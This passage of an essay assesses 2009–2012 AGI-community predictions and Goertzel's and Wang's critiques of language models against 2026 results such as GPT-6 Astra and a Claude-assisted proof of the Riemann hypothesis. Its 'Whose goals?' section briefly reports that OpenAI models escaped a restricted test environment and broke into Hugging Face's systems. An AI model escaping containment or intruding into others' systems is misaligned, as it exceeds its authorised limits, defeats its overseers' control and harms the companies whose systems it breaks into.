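Those respondents were wrong about the cost. The blogger among them saw no compelling reason to spend time and money on teaching a machine to imitate human weaknesses. A language model needed no such teaching because it had already learned slang, mistakes and moods from its training text, and a prompt was enough to bring them out.

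Machines reached the milestones in the order of the respondents' median dates: schoolwork, then the short Turing tests, then mathematics that is arguably of Nobel quality. But the gaps were much smaller than the respondents expected. Their medians put 15 years between third-grade work and Nobel-quality science, and the actual gap was perhaps five. If the Turing test has to last an hour and use expert judges, the science comes before it, as the minority predicted.

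### Did an integrative design win?

The survey also asked which kind of software the first AGIs would use. Seven of the options were single techniques, including neural networks, evolutionary learning, logic for uncertain knowledge and probability theory. The eighth was "an integrative design combining multiple paradigms". A strong majority thought integrative designs more likely to make the critical contribution than any single technique. Probability theory did best among the single techniques, but none had strong support from more than a few people.

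On a strict reading, this forecast failed. In 2009, an integrative design meant something like OpenCog, in which people choose several methods that work on different principles and connect them. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test as one neural network with a page of instructions. It had no logic engine, evolutionary search or hand-coded knowledge. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, but this adjusts the weights of the same network and adds no separate part. Tools don't change this conclusion much either, because using a calculator doesn't make a mathematician a hybrid of two kinds of mind.

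On a more generous reading, the majority in 2009 was correct that no single technique would be enough for the hardest tasks, although it did not foresee which one would be central. A system built by 2026 to do research may combine a language model with reinforcement learning, a search through many attempted solutions, software that runs programs or checks proofs, and files of notes. AI researchers developed several of these methods separately over decades. Reinforcement learning was a distinct addition to Soar, and search is about as old as AI itself. The parts other than the language model also contribute to the results. Frieder's agents for the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, for example, depend on testing their hypotheses by running the programs they write.

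The survey's wording allows either interpretation. A leading language model can still converse, write programs and pass examinations without its tools and search, but the other parts can do almost nothing general without the model. This is quite different from the mutual help between methods that Goertzel expected, so the strict reading is closer to what the respondents probably meant. Under the generous reading, the forecast could hardly have turned out wrong, because nearly any large software system combines several methods.

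Supporters of probability theory could also claim some credit, since language models work with probabilities too. But respondents who chose it over neural networks in 2009 were probably thinking of explicit models such as OpenCog's PLN, in which a person can read what each probability refers to.

Opinion appeared less one-sided by the end of 2012, though this may be because the question was different. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most professions, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. These are some of the results for all 170 respondents, 72 of whom belonged to the AGI group.

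| Approach | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| A method still completely unknown | 33% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |
| Bayesian nets (networks of explicit probabilities) | 3% |

More than a third of respondents chose each of the main ingredients of an LLM: neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. The AGI group's choices did not differ significantly from the other groups', except that 46% of them chose whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain, while none of the highly cited researchers did. So the AGI community was not especially hostile to neural networks. Respondents were not asked about combinations, so the poll cannot show how many expected those three ingredients to be nearly sufficient together.

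### What money could buy

Survey respondents estimated how their dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, some read $1 billion instead. Whichever figure they saw, most moved their dates by only a few years.

Respondents who doubted that more funding would speed up AGI gave several reasons. Some thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money would not produce. One said that AGI would depend on tools built with earlier tools, and that these would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Others feared that scholars would turn to fundraising and administration, or that a rich field would suppress dissent. Several preferred modest grants for many groups to one enormous project, and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s, which was well funded but followed a single paradigm and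 failed. Baum and colleagues thought this scepticism was probably sincere, since the respondents themselves would have received the money.

The blogging respondent thought that a good team could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, but that a government would not know which team to choose. He therefore proposed spending $2–4 billion over the decade, starting with many teams and moving the money towards those with the best results.

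The survey's hypothetical $100 billion no longer looks extravagant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment, much of it for data centres and their chips. Not all of this was for AI, and very little was for research in the sense the survey meant.

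The respondents were most clearly wrong about concentrating funding. They especially doubted the value of putting a great deal of money into a few approaches, but the industry put most of its money into one, large language models, which kept performing better as they grew. No architecture at AGI-09 could have improved with funding in this way. Ten times the budget would have paid for more programmers to write rules and modules for Soar or OpenCog by hand, but it would not have made either design learn more.

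They have a better case if the question is what $100 billion would have achieved in 2010. The transformer was not introduced until 2017, the chips of 2010 were far slower, and much of the money would probably have gone to methods that did not scale. The respondent who said that tools take time to mature was right, but money made a very large difference once the tools existed.

### A roadmap from birth to adulthood

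Seven months after the survey, a group of AGI researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan how the field could measure its progress. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *AI Magazine* as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The twelve authors, including Goertzel, thought the greatest non-technical obstacle was the lack of a common way to compare results.

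The 2012 roadmap's goal was Nilsson's version of human-level AI, a machine that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The starting point was harder to agree on because every project began somewhere different, so the roadmap follows human development from birth to adulthood. One axis shows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages, from the infant who learns to grasp and crawl to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other is based on the work of Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from their culture's tools, such as books and calculators.

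The researchers placed test scenarios on this map, each a set of tasks in a particular environment. Adams and colleagues count seven scenarios but describe them under six headings. They left the detailed tasks and scoring for later, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Scenario | What the machine has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn unfamiliar games from the picture, sound and score | Partly met |
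| Preschool learning | Show a young child's abilities in a virtual or robot preschool | Verbal tasks met, physical ones not |
| Reading comprehension | Complete a grade-school reading course, including picture books | Within reach of models that take text and images |
| Story or scene comprehension | Describe a film in words, or turn a story into a film | Largely met |
| School learning | Join a high-school class through a simulated classroom | Academic level exceeded, social part unclear |
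| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Not met under the full rules |

Progress came first on video games. Adams and colleagues wanted one system that could learn games its developers had never seen. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, many of them to the level of a human tester. It met only part of the requirement, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the network on each game, for far longer than a person needs.

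Reading and schoolwork followed with the language models of the early 2020s, and films soon afterwards, once models could take in and generate video. One of the sample preschool tasks is a classic test of whether a child understands false beliefs. Sam sees Ben put a ball in the red box and then leaves the room. Ben moves the ball to the blue box, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks it is. Current LLMs can easily do this when the task is described in words. Another task requires a body, because a teacher bends a robot into a position that it must later repeat.

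The Wozniak test is named after Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Under the roadmap's rules, the robot knocks and explains itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots. It then has to find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but not get physical help. It should also cope with missing parts, for instance by recognizing that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. Adams and colleagues note that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week's practice. Robots have since made coffee in demonstrations, but their developers had prepared for the kitchens and machines used.

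Human development turned out to be a poor guide to the order in which machines would acquire abilities. Machines reached university-level mathematics before they could reliably tidy up a set of blocks in an unfamiliar room, which is close to the reverse of a child's progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that adult reasoning is easier to build into machines than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

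Adams and colleagues had partly protected themselves against this by refusing to order the competencies. They wrote that researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually wanted perception and movement to come before language, while those who worked with logic preferred to start with language and reasoning. A fixed order would have favoured one side. Deep learning went on to master images before language, but language long before movement.

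The 2012 roadmap also describes how a system could cheat on a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a program that recognises each task and hands it to a separate specialist. LLMs don't do this, since they use the same weights for reading, arithmetic and the false-belief test. They also meet the roadmap's first requirement for an architecture, that new tasks should not need reprogramming. The roadmap's main example of a system that failed this requirement was IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. LLMs fall short of the last requirement, incremental learning during use.

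Adams and colleagues warned that no precise measure was possible, but offered a rule of thumb. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of their 14 competency areas, in several scenarios, would be interesting progress towards AGI. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% its makers could say they were almost there. Language models do well in communication, reasoning and quantitative skills, and in much of planning, social understanding and creation. They have little or no ability in physical skills, touch and smell, and only a borrowed form of episodic memory. They are probably between 50% and 90%, though counting the sub-areas differently could change the figure a good deal.

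### Goertzel's own dates

The roadmap gives no dates. Goertzel has offered several, most of them earlier than his respondents' medians. In 2006 he predicted a positive Singularity within ten years if people really tried. In 2018 he joked that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday. In early 2024 he said, more seriously, that it was plausible within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032.

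Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that people who predict the arrival of AI most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions look no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that failed. Goertzel's forecasts of about ten years, eight years, and three to eight years are shorter, and they have shrunk as the technology improved.

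The 2006 forecast is hard to hold against him because it depended on people trying, and he could say that hardly anyone was, at least in the way he had in mind. His joke has held up well. By the end of 2026 machines had met or nearly met three of the four milestones in his survey, though he does not regard that as AGI.

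## The community's criticisms of deep learning and language models

Goertzel's doubts about neural networks predate ChatGPT. In 2015 he wrote that emergentist systems were sometimes very strong at recognising patterns, learning from rewards and recalling associations, but that nobody had yet shown how a system without symbols could manage "abstract reasoning or complex language processing". He quoted that sentence in his 2023 paper on generative AI and conceded that the part about language was no longer true, because LLMs handled complex language quite well, but he did not withdraw the part about reasoning.

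At the AGI-15 conference, Goertzel proposed a common cause for two known faults of image-recognition networks. A network could confidently label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, and it could misclassify a photograph it had previously got right after a change too small for a person to notice. He suggested that these networks did not represent a scene as parts and relations between parts, such as wheels attached to a car. He expected the same weakness to make them hard to combine with the other components of an AGI system.

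Wang and Xiang Li raised a different objection at AGI-16. Machine learning usually means finding a function that fits many examples of inputs and correct outputs. In NARS, learning means reorganising the system's knowledge in response to experience, with no separate training period and no final function. Wang and Li thought this kind of learning was more fundamental to AGI. Their objection is about how a system learns, so high benchmark scores don't directly address it.

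Goertzel wrote in 2023 that there had been no principled argument against LLMs reaching the level they did, and that most researchers' intuitions had been too pessimistic. This fairly describes his own 2015 sentence, in which he wrote about what people had shown, not what was possible. The failure of those intuitions is also a reason for caution about the 2023 paper, which relies on intuition at its most important point.

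In the paper, Goertzel argues that improving LLMs step by step is not a practical route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. His claim covers chatbots, fine-tuned models and hybrids in which an LLM directs other tools, such as a calculator or a proof checker. It does not cover systems with radically new elements, such as a network trained jointly with a large knowledge graph. By his standard, a "human-capable" AGI must match people in every major aspect of intelligence, so a single lasting gap would disqualify a system.

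### Falsehoods and clichés

LLMs sometimes state invented facts fluently, a fault known as hallucination. Goertzel blamed the training objective. The most probable continuation is usually true if the fact appears often in the training text, but otherwise a false statement that resembles true ones may be the most probable.

In one of his examples, a user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists. It gave five, with links, but none of the works existed. One link led to a paper on grain mixes for the ground beneath roads. In a more harmful case, ChatGPT accused a law professor of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the newspaper article ChatGPT cited about it did not exist.

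Goertzel thought modest changes could partly solve the problem. Developers might train a model together with a store of facts, or make it output imprecise probabilities that show how uncertain its outputs are. An ordinary LLM gives each possible token a single probability and has no separate measure of the evidence behind it, such as the confidence value in NARS. A thorough solution, however, he thought would need an architecture that routinely compares its hypotheses with reality.

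Later training has weakened his explanation, because developers now also reward models for correct answers, not just likely ones. This training can also encourage guessing if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Overconfidence persisted into late 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude put the chance of someone proving the hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". When Claude reviewed its mistakes, the biggest was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. Forecasters on Metaculus were wrong too, still predicting 2035 a week before the announcement, but Claude had also dismissed every higher estimate without good grounds.

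Goertzel gave the same explanation for dull writing as for false statements, which is that the most probable next phrase is sometimes false and often a cliché. When he asked GPT-4 for a quirkier advertisement for Toronto, it wrote "a city that's as diverse as your favorite playlist". He also asked for a beat poem honouring failure and got rhymed verse about neon dreams and wailing saxophones, although beat poetry doesn't usually rhyme. When he asked for a poem without stanzas, GPT-4 still wrote stanzas. He found the poems lifeless compared with Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure".

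His colleague Alexey Potapov was more precise about what was missing. He thought that neural networks could combine features they had observed but not ideas they had to understand. An image generator can draw a cat-dragon it has never seen by blending the visual features of cats and dragons. To draw a spaceship using a planet's gravity to change course, it would have to understand how spaceships and gravity work, unless its training data included pictures of the manoeuvre.

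A few poems from one model are weak evidence of a permanent limit, and poetry has no agreed measure of quality. Goertzel still held much the same view in September 2026, after using OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Two months later, a mathematician working with Claude described being "in awe" of its ideas.

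### Models of the world and of other minds

For Goertzel, a world model is a part of a mind whose structure mirrors that of something outside it. He accepted that transformers could learn simple world models. Researchers had trained a network called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board, but they could still read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. In another experiment, a language model that had learned what "north" and "east" meant on a simple grid could work out "south" and "west".

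Goertzel regarded these as toy worlds because the training data covered nearly all the relations in them. Text covers the real world much less completely, so he expected an LLM's representation of it to consist of fragments that do not quite agree. ChatGPT got fewer than half the questions right on StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning. It also once drew a picture out of keyboard characters and then could not recognise it. The physicist Matt Hodgson found that GPT-3.5 reliably explained well-known physics but failed at detailed calculations for a specific case.

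ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, is a harder test of this ability. It places an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7% with standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

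This is strong evidence against the idea that an LLM can model only what its training data has covered thoroughly. However, the environments are small and follow consistent rules, unlike a kitchen or a company, so Astra's scores don't show that its knowledge of the wider world is coherent.

Goertzel was equally doubtful that language models had theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 solved 92% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 predicted that she would expect chocolate and be surprised when she opened the bag.

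Many similar puzzles are online, so Goertzel gave more weight to broader tests by Maarten Sap and colleagues. In those tests, GPT-4 correctly answered only 60% of one set of questions about mental states. He thought the deeper problem was that people understand others partly by comparing them with themselves, but an LLM has no life history to draw on and does not observe its own thinking.

Goertzel suspects that LLMs can reproduce social behaviour without fully understanding the other person. Current LLMs solve written false-belief tasks easily, which removes much of his evidence but doesn't show how they do it. In the Turing test experiments, GPT-4.5 was convincing only after the researchers had told it what kind of person to imitate. That result fits his suspicion, although the test did not measure such understanding directly.

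### What a single pass can compute

Transformers also have a mathematical limit. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Goertzel cites a 2020 analysis by Michael Hahn, who found that such a network cannot handle some kinds of nested structure unless its number of layers, or of components that compare tokens, grows with the input. One example is checking whether thousands of nested round and square brackets match.

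A person can solve that problem on paper by writing down each opening bracket and crossing off the latest one when its partner appears. An LLM can also use written notes. Dale Schuurmans showed that a Google language model, with an external memory and no change to its weights, could imitate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and storage.

Goertzel acknowledged this result and called the link between Hahn's limit and the practical failures of LLMs fairly indirect. The limit restricts what a network can do in one pass, so it matters even less for later models, which routinely write out long intermediate steps and may make many thousands of passes before answering.

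### Errors that multiply

Long notes are useful only if they are correct. Goertzel's strongest argument against LLM reasoning was that nonsense "compounds multiplicatively" over many steps. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The numbers below illustrate his point.

| Chance that each step is correct | All of 100 steps correct | All of 1,000 steps correct |
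|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for conversation, but it would almost certainly make a mistake in a thousand-step proof. Goertzel similarly argued that developers might reduce errors enough to satisfy users but not enough for serious research.

ChatGPT made many mistakes in 2023. In a high-school problem, it stated that the greatest common divisor of some number and 18 was 5, although 5 does not divide 18. It also failed a question that the logician Selmer Bringsjord presented at AGI-23, which asked for an integer *n* such that, if *n* is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any integer that isn't prime, such as 4, is a correct answer, because an "if–then" statement with a false condition counts as true in standard logic. By September 2023, GPT-4 could answer the question with a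 tool for running code.

On SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, no system scored above 36%, even with tools and careful prompting. Goertzel also cited a study that found GPT-3's individual deductions were usually sound. The model had more trouble with planning, and did not systematically explore its options when several valid steps were available.

Checking each step can keep errors from accumulating in a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets 90% of its steps right and a perfect checker rejects every wrong one, the model needs about 1.1 attempts per step on average. A thousand-step chain then takes around 1,100 attempts and contains no errors. Without the checker, the chance of getting all the steps right would be practically zero.

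The checker has to be very reliable, though. If it misses 1% of wrong steps, about 0.11% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and the whole chain has a 33% chance of being correct. An LLM reviewing its own work may miss far more, especially if it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error.

Goertzel's paper describes a method in which GPT-4 wrote a program to verify each answer, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54% to 84%. But he warned that removing nonsense does not necessarily produce sense. A checker can reject false steps without supplying the right one, and it can accept true statements that don't help solve the problem.

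The formula *pⁿ* assumes that errors are never corrected, but a model that can correct its mistakes does not have to get everything right the first time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helps models learn to do this. In some successful attempts, the model corrects a mistake or abandons an approach that isn't working, so training reinforces those habits too.

Language models have since surpassed the 36% ceiling. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose research-level problems are much harder than SciBench's university exercises.

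### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In 2023 Goertzel wrote that "it feels very intuitively clear to me" that no variation on transformers would reach human-level complex reasoning, which he equated with PhD-level research. He was less sure how far short they would fall.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from attempts at about 4,000 problems and formed 372 families of related results. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) explains that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so people could not have guided the work much along the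 way.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed the result within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

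In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reports his own check, in which one checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. Even at a rate of one random error per million declarations, an unchecked proof of that length would have had only a 23% chance of being error-free. Compounding errors are a real danger in long proofs, but they don't stop an LLM from producing one when a reliable checker is available.

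Claude contributed ideas to the research as well as calculation, but Alpöge, a very capable mathematician, chose the direction. He writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right situation in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, one construction had to be repeated many times in a chain, and Claude suggested a chain whose length was the square root of the size of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians.

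The two results support each other. OpenAI's manuscripts needed little human guidance, but the problems may have happened to suit the model. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this does not explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because people had named the problem in advance as a sign of very powerful AI. These results and the Anthropic model's results on the 3SUM and shortest-path problems refute Goertzel's prediction for mathematics, since LLMs have done research in the field that would make a professional mathematician's career.

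Goertzel could object that these models might contain something new, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their full designs, but he would then have to say which new ingredient made the difference. He can't dismiss the results just because the models used Lean, since his own definition included LLMs that direct symbolic tools. His broader claim that LLMs can only recycle what they have seen also looks wrong, unless "recycling" covers most of what mathematicians do.

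His prediction also covered science, economics and philosophy, where the evidence is weaker. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes an 83-page paper on a quantum theory of gravity, which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with extensive help from Astra. Physicists are still disputing it. Lean can check whether an equation follows from its assumptions, but testing whether those assumptions describe nature requires experiments. Separately, Astra led the detailed proof work on a long-standing problem about defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who supplied the strategy, called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

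Even in mathematics, a proof checker doesn't verify everything. In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes. Somebody also has to check that a formal statement means what it should. People had done this beforehand for the Riemann hypothesis, but when Anthropic's Claude proved that VP and VNP, two important classes of algebraic problems, are different, only AI readers compared the formal statement with the original conjecture.

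Understanding a proof can take longer than verifying it. Luke Sernau and collaborators soon reduced Alpöge's 17-million-line proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, began a guide for human readers that had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses from the Lean version. The original proof was correct but much longer than necessary. This gives some support to researchers who associate intelligence with finding compact explanations, although AI systems are also helping to simplify the proof.

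### Wang's missing inference rules

Wang's criticism is harder to test with a proof because it concerns how a system reaches its conclusions. In his April 2025 talk on the limits of LLMs, Wang defined reasoning as deriving new knowledge from existing knowledge, step by step. In logic, each step follows an inference rule. He noted that a minor change to a problem may turn an LLM's success into a failure, but that the next version usually fixes some of these failures, so individual failures can't show whether LLMs have a fundamental limitation.

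His argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "rule". "If there is lightning, there will be thunder" is an implication, knowledge about the world that a system can learn, doubt or reject. A derivation rule is a step the system performs, such as concluding *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", whatever *P* and *Q* are about.

Wang cites Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise to show why the difference matters. The tortoise accepts *P* and accepts "if *P* then *Q*", but won't accept *Q*. Achilles adds another premise, that if both statements are true, then *Q* is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still refuses to conclude *Q*, and Achilles could go on adding premises forever. To reach the conclusion, a mind has to apply a rule at some point as well as agree that it is correct.

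According to Wang, people can teach an LLM inference rules, but it will learn them as implications, like its knowledge of lightning. It can therefore solve many "reasoning problems" without having a "reasoning mechanism" in the traditional sense. By contrast, NARS's designers built in its inference rules, and it learns its beliefs from experience.

He gave several reasons why a neural network could not learn true inference rules. It would have to bind variables, so that *P* could stand for lightning in one problem and a tax law in the next. It would also need higher-level rules to keep its rules consistent as it learned them. And it would have to choose a suitable logic for each problem.

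The distinction is useful, but trained LLMs do not clearly belong on one side of it. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Question | Derivation rule | Implication | Trained LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What form does it take? | Procedure | Statement | Mostly procedure, since the weights process the input directly |
| Where does it come from? | Built in | Acquired | Acquired, but mostly before use |
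| What is it based on? | Form | Experience | Experience, perhaps including general forms |
| How does it operate? | Automatically | When the system decides to use it | Automatically |

When an LLM is given *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", its network performs operations that make *Q* a likely continuation, rather than looking up sentences stored in its weights. Carroll's tortoise, by contrast, accepts all the premises but never acts on them. Training happens before the model is used, so its effect is somewhat like that of evolution, which Wang himself names as the source of innate inference rules in animals.

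The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Wang's argument, because Lean, which guaranteed that every step was valid, has the kind of fixed inference rules he considers essential. Claude found the steps and had to be right most of the time, but not always.

A better test would ask an LLM without tools to make long deductions with meaningless terms, such as "all wugs are daxes". If its accuracy stayed the same when the words, their order and the subject changed, it would be behaving as though it applied rules to the form of the statements. Researchers could also look inside the network for a single mechanism that handles variables the same way across many subjects. In Anthropic's experiment with the passage in Spanish, several of Claude's answers depended on the same internal pattern. This is a small step towards finding such a mechanism, but it did not show that Claude had a general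 inference rule.

Wang would have to accept such a mechanism as a reasoning mechanism, even though training produced it. If he counts every learned rule as an implication simply because the network learned it, his claim would be true by definition and would place no limit on what LLMs can do. His criticism that LLMs are weak in validity, reliability, justification and explanation is more testable. In mathematics, outside software such as Lean can greatly improve the first three, but no equivalent exists for most everyday reasoning.

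### Whose goals?

Goertzel also objected that LLMs have no goals of their own. He used Stan Franklin's distinction between a program, which responds when someone runs it, and an agent, which acts over time for its own purposes. On this view, ChatGPT was a program. AutoGPT, a popular experiment in 2023, wrapped GPT-4 in software that turned a user's goal into a plan and prompted the model to carry out each step. Goertzel considered AutoGPT more like an agent, but an extremely simple one.

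Goertzel thought a better design could pursue a user's goal more effectively, but that this would still be unlike human motivation. People's goals develop and change over their lives, and even a task from an employer has to fit with their other interests. For related reasons, he doubted that a system with no perspective of its own could be a good artist or fully understand what makes a statement true for different communities.

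Language agents have become much better at pursuing goals that people set, but they can also adopt intermediate goals that nobody intended. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice-president, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what users intended.

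The break-in shows initiative, but not the kind of goals Goertzel meant, which grow out of a life. He still seems right that language models differ from people in this way, but it is less clear that the difference limits their intelligence. Claude contributed important ideas to a proof that Alpöge had chosen to pursue, so a system can be inventive in solving a problem it didn't choose. Researchers who want AI to remain under human control may also see a lack of independent goals as an advantage.

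### Learning that lasts

The criticism that has held up best is that deployed LLMs do not learn continually. All the architectures from Soar to OpenCog are meant to update an agent's long-term knowledge from experience while it works. As of December 2026, an LLM's weights normally stay fixed during use, and Musser names learning as a weakness of current models.

Learning something quickly is different from retaining it. In 2023 Goertzel wrote that LLMs could adapt only to relatively minor variations on their training data. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with that, since it had to discover the rules of unfamiliar environments and did so in fewer actions than people usually needed. But it stored what it discovered as text or saved reasoning, and its weights did not change.

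An agent with fixed weights that joins an accounting firm can write down that one client always sends invoices late, and read the note the next time. Notes work less well for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as sensing which unusual transactions deserve a second look. A new employee gets better at this over hundreds of cases. The agent can store the cases and look them up, but reading more examples may not be as effective as changing the network that interprets them.

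Developers have good reasons not to let every conversation change the weights. Training a network on new material can damage what it already knows (catastrophic forgetting). A model shared by millions of people could also absorb one user's mistakes or secrets, or be sabotaged. Companies can instead collect data, test a new version and release it to everyone, so the model line still learns, but in large steps that its developers control.

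NARS avoids some of these problems by storing beliefs separately, so it can correct one belief without retraining the others. But NARS, ACT-R and Soar have not come close to an LLM's breadth of knowledge by learning while running.

Goertzel thought companies could address this without adopting a very different approach to AI. His list of modest improvements included updating the weights as new data arrives and adding external memory. If he was right, the lack of continual learning is a gap in current products, not proof that the underlying method is a dead end. Wang has a stronger reason to object, because his definition makes adaptation to experience the essence of intelligence. For him, a model that could prove any theorem but never learn from its work would still lack the most important part of intelligence.

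### The AGI Society examines GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the "AGI era" had begun. Speaking for himself, Brockman also said, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September.

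Gary Marcus replied within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". NVIDIA's chips run much of the world's AI, so Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) followed on 10 September. It points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with a wide range of tests that researchers had proposed. These include the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, robot control, driving, and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design.

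Astra's scores were uneven. It reached 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It judged that the results covered several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. ARC Prize had likewise warned against treating a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

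The Society also asked which system deserves the credit. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Huang's and Brockman's claims were about Astra, which could not necessarily have done alone what the two models did together.

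Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one of the standards in the comparison, a set of ten very different tasks. They would regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence, so an AI system could be as general as a person and still fail.

Other researchers dispute what generality means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because learning to predict language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. He treats generality and skill as separate, so an early LLM could be general without being very good, just as a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another long-standing AGI researcher, does not consider breadth enough. He expects a truly intelligent system to be smaller than a human mind,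 to have read less than a person, and to learn and reason better.

By Agüera y Arcas's definition, Astra was not the first AGI. It fails Bach's definition because it needed an enormous amount of text and computing power. It also fails Goertzel's human-capable standard, which includes physical skills and lasting memory, and Wang's, which requires learning from experience. Nilsson's test of paid work is the most practical of these standards and perhaps the closest to what Huang and Brockman had in mind. However, scores on sample tasks cannot show how many whole jobs Astra could do.

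## Cognitive-architecture ideas in language-model agents

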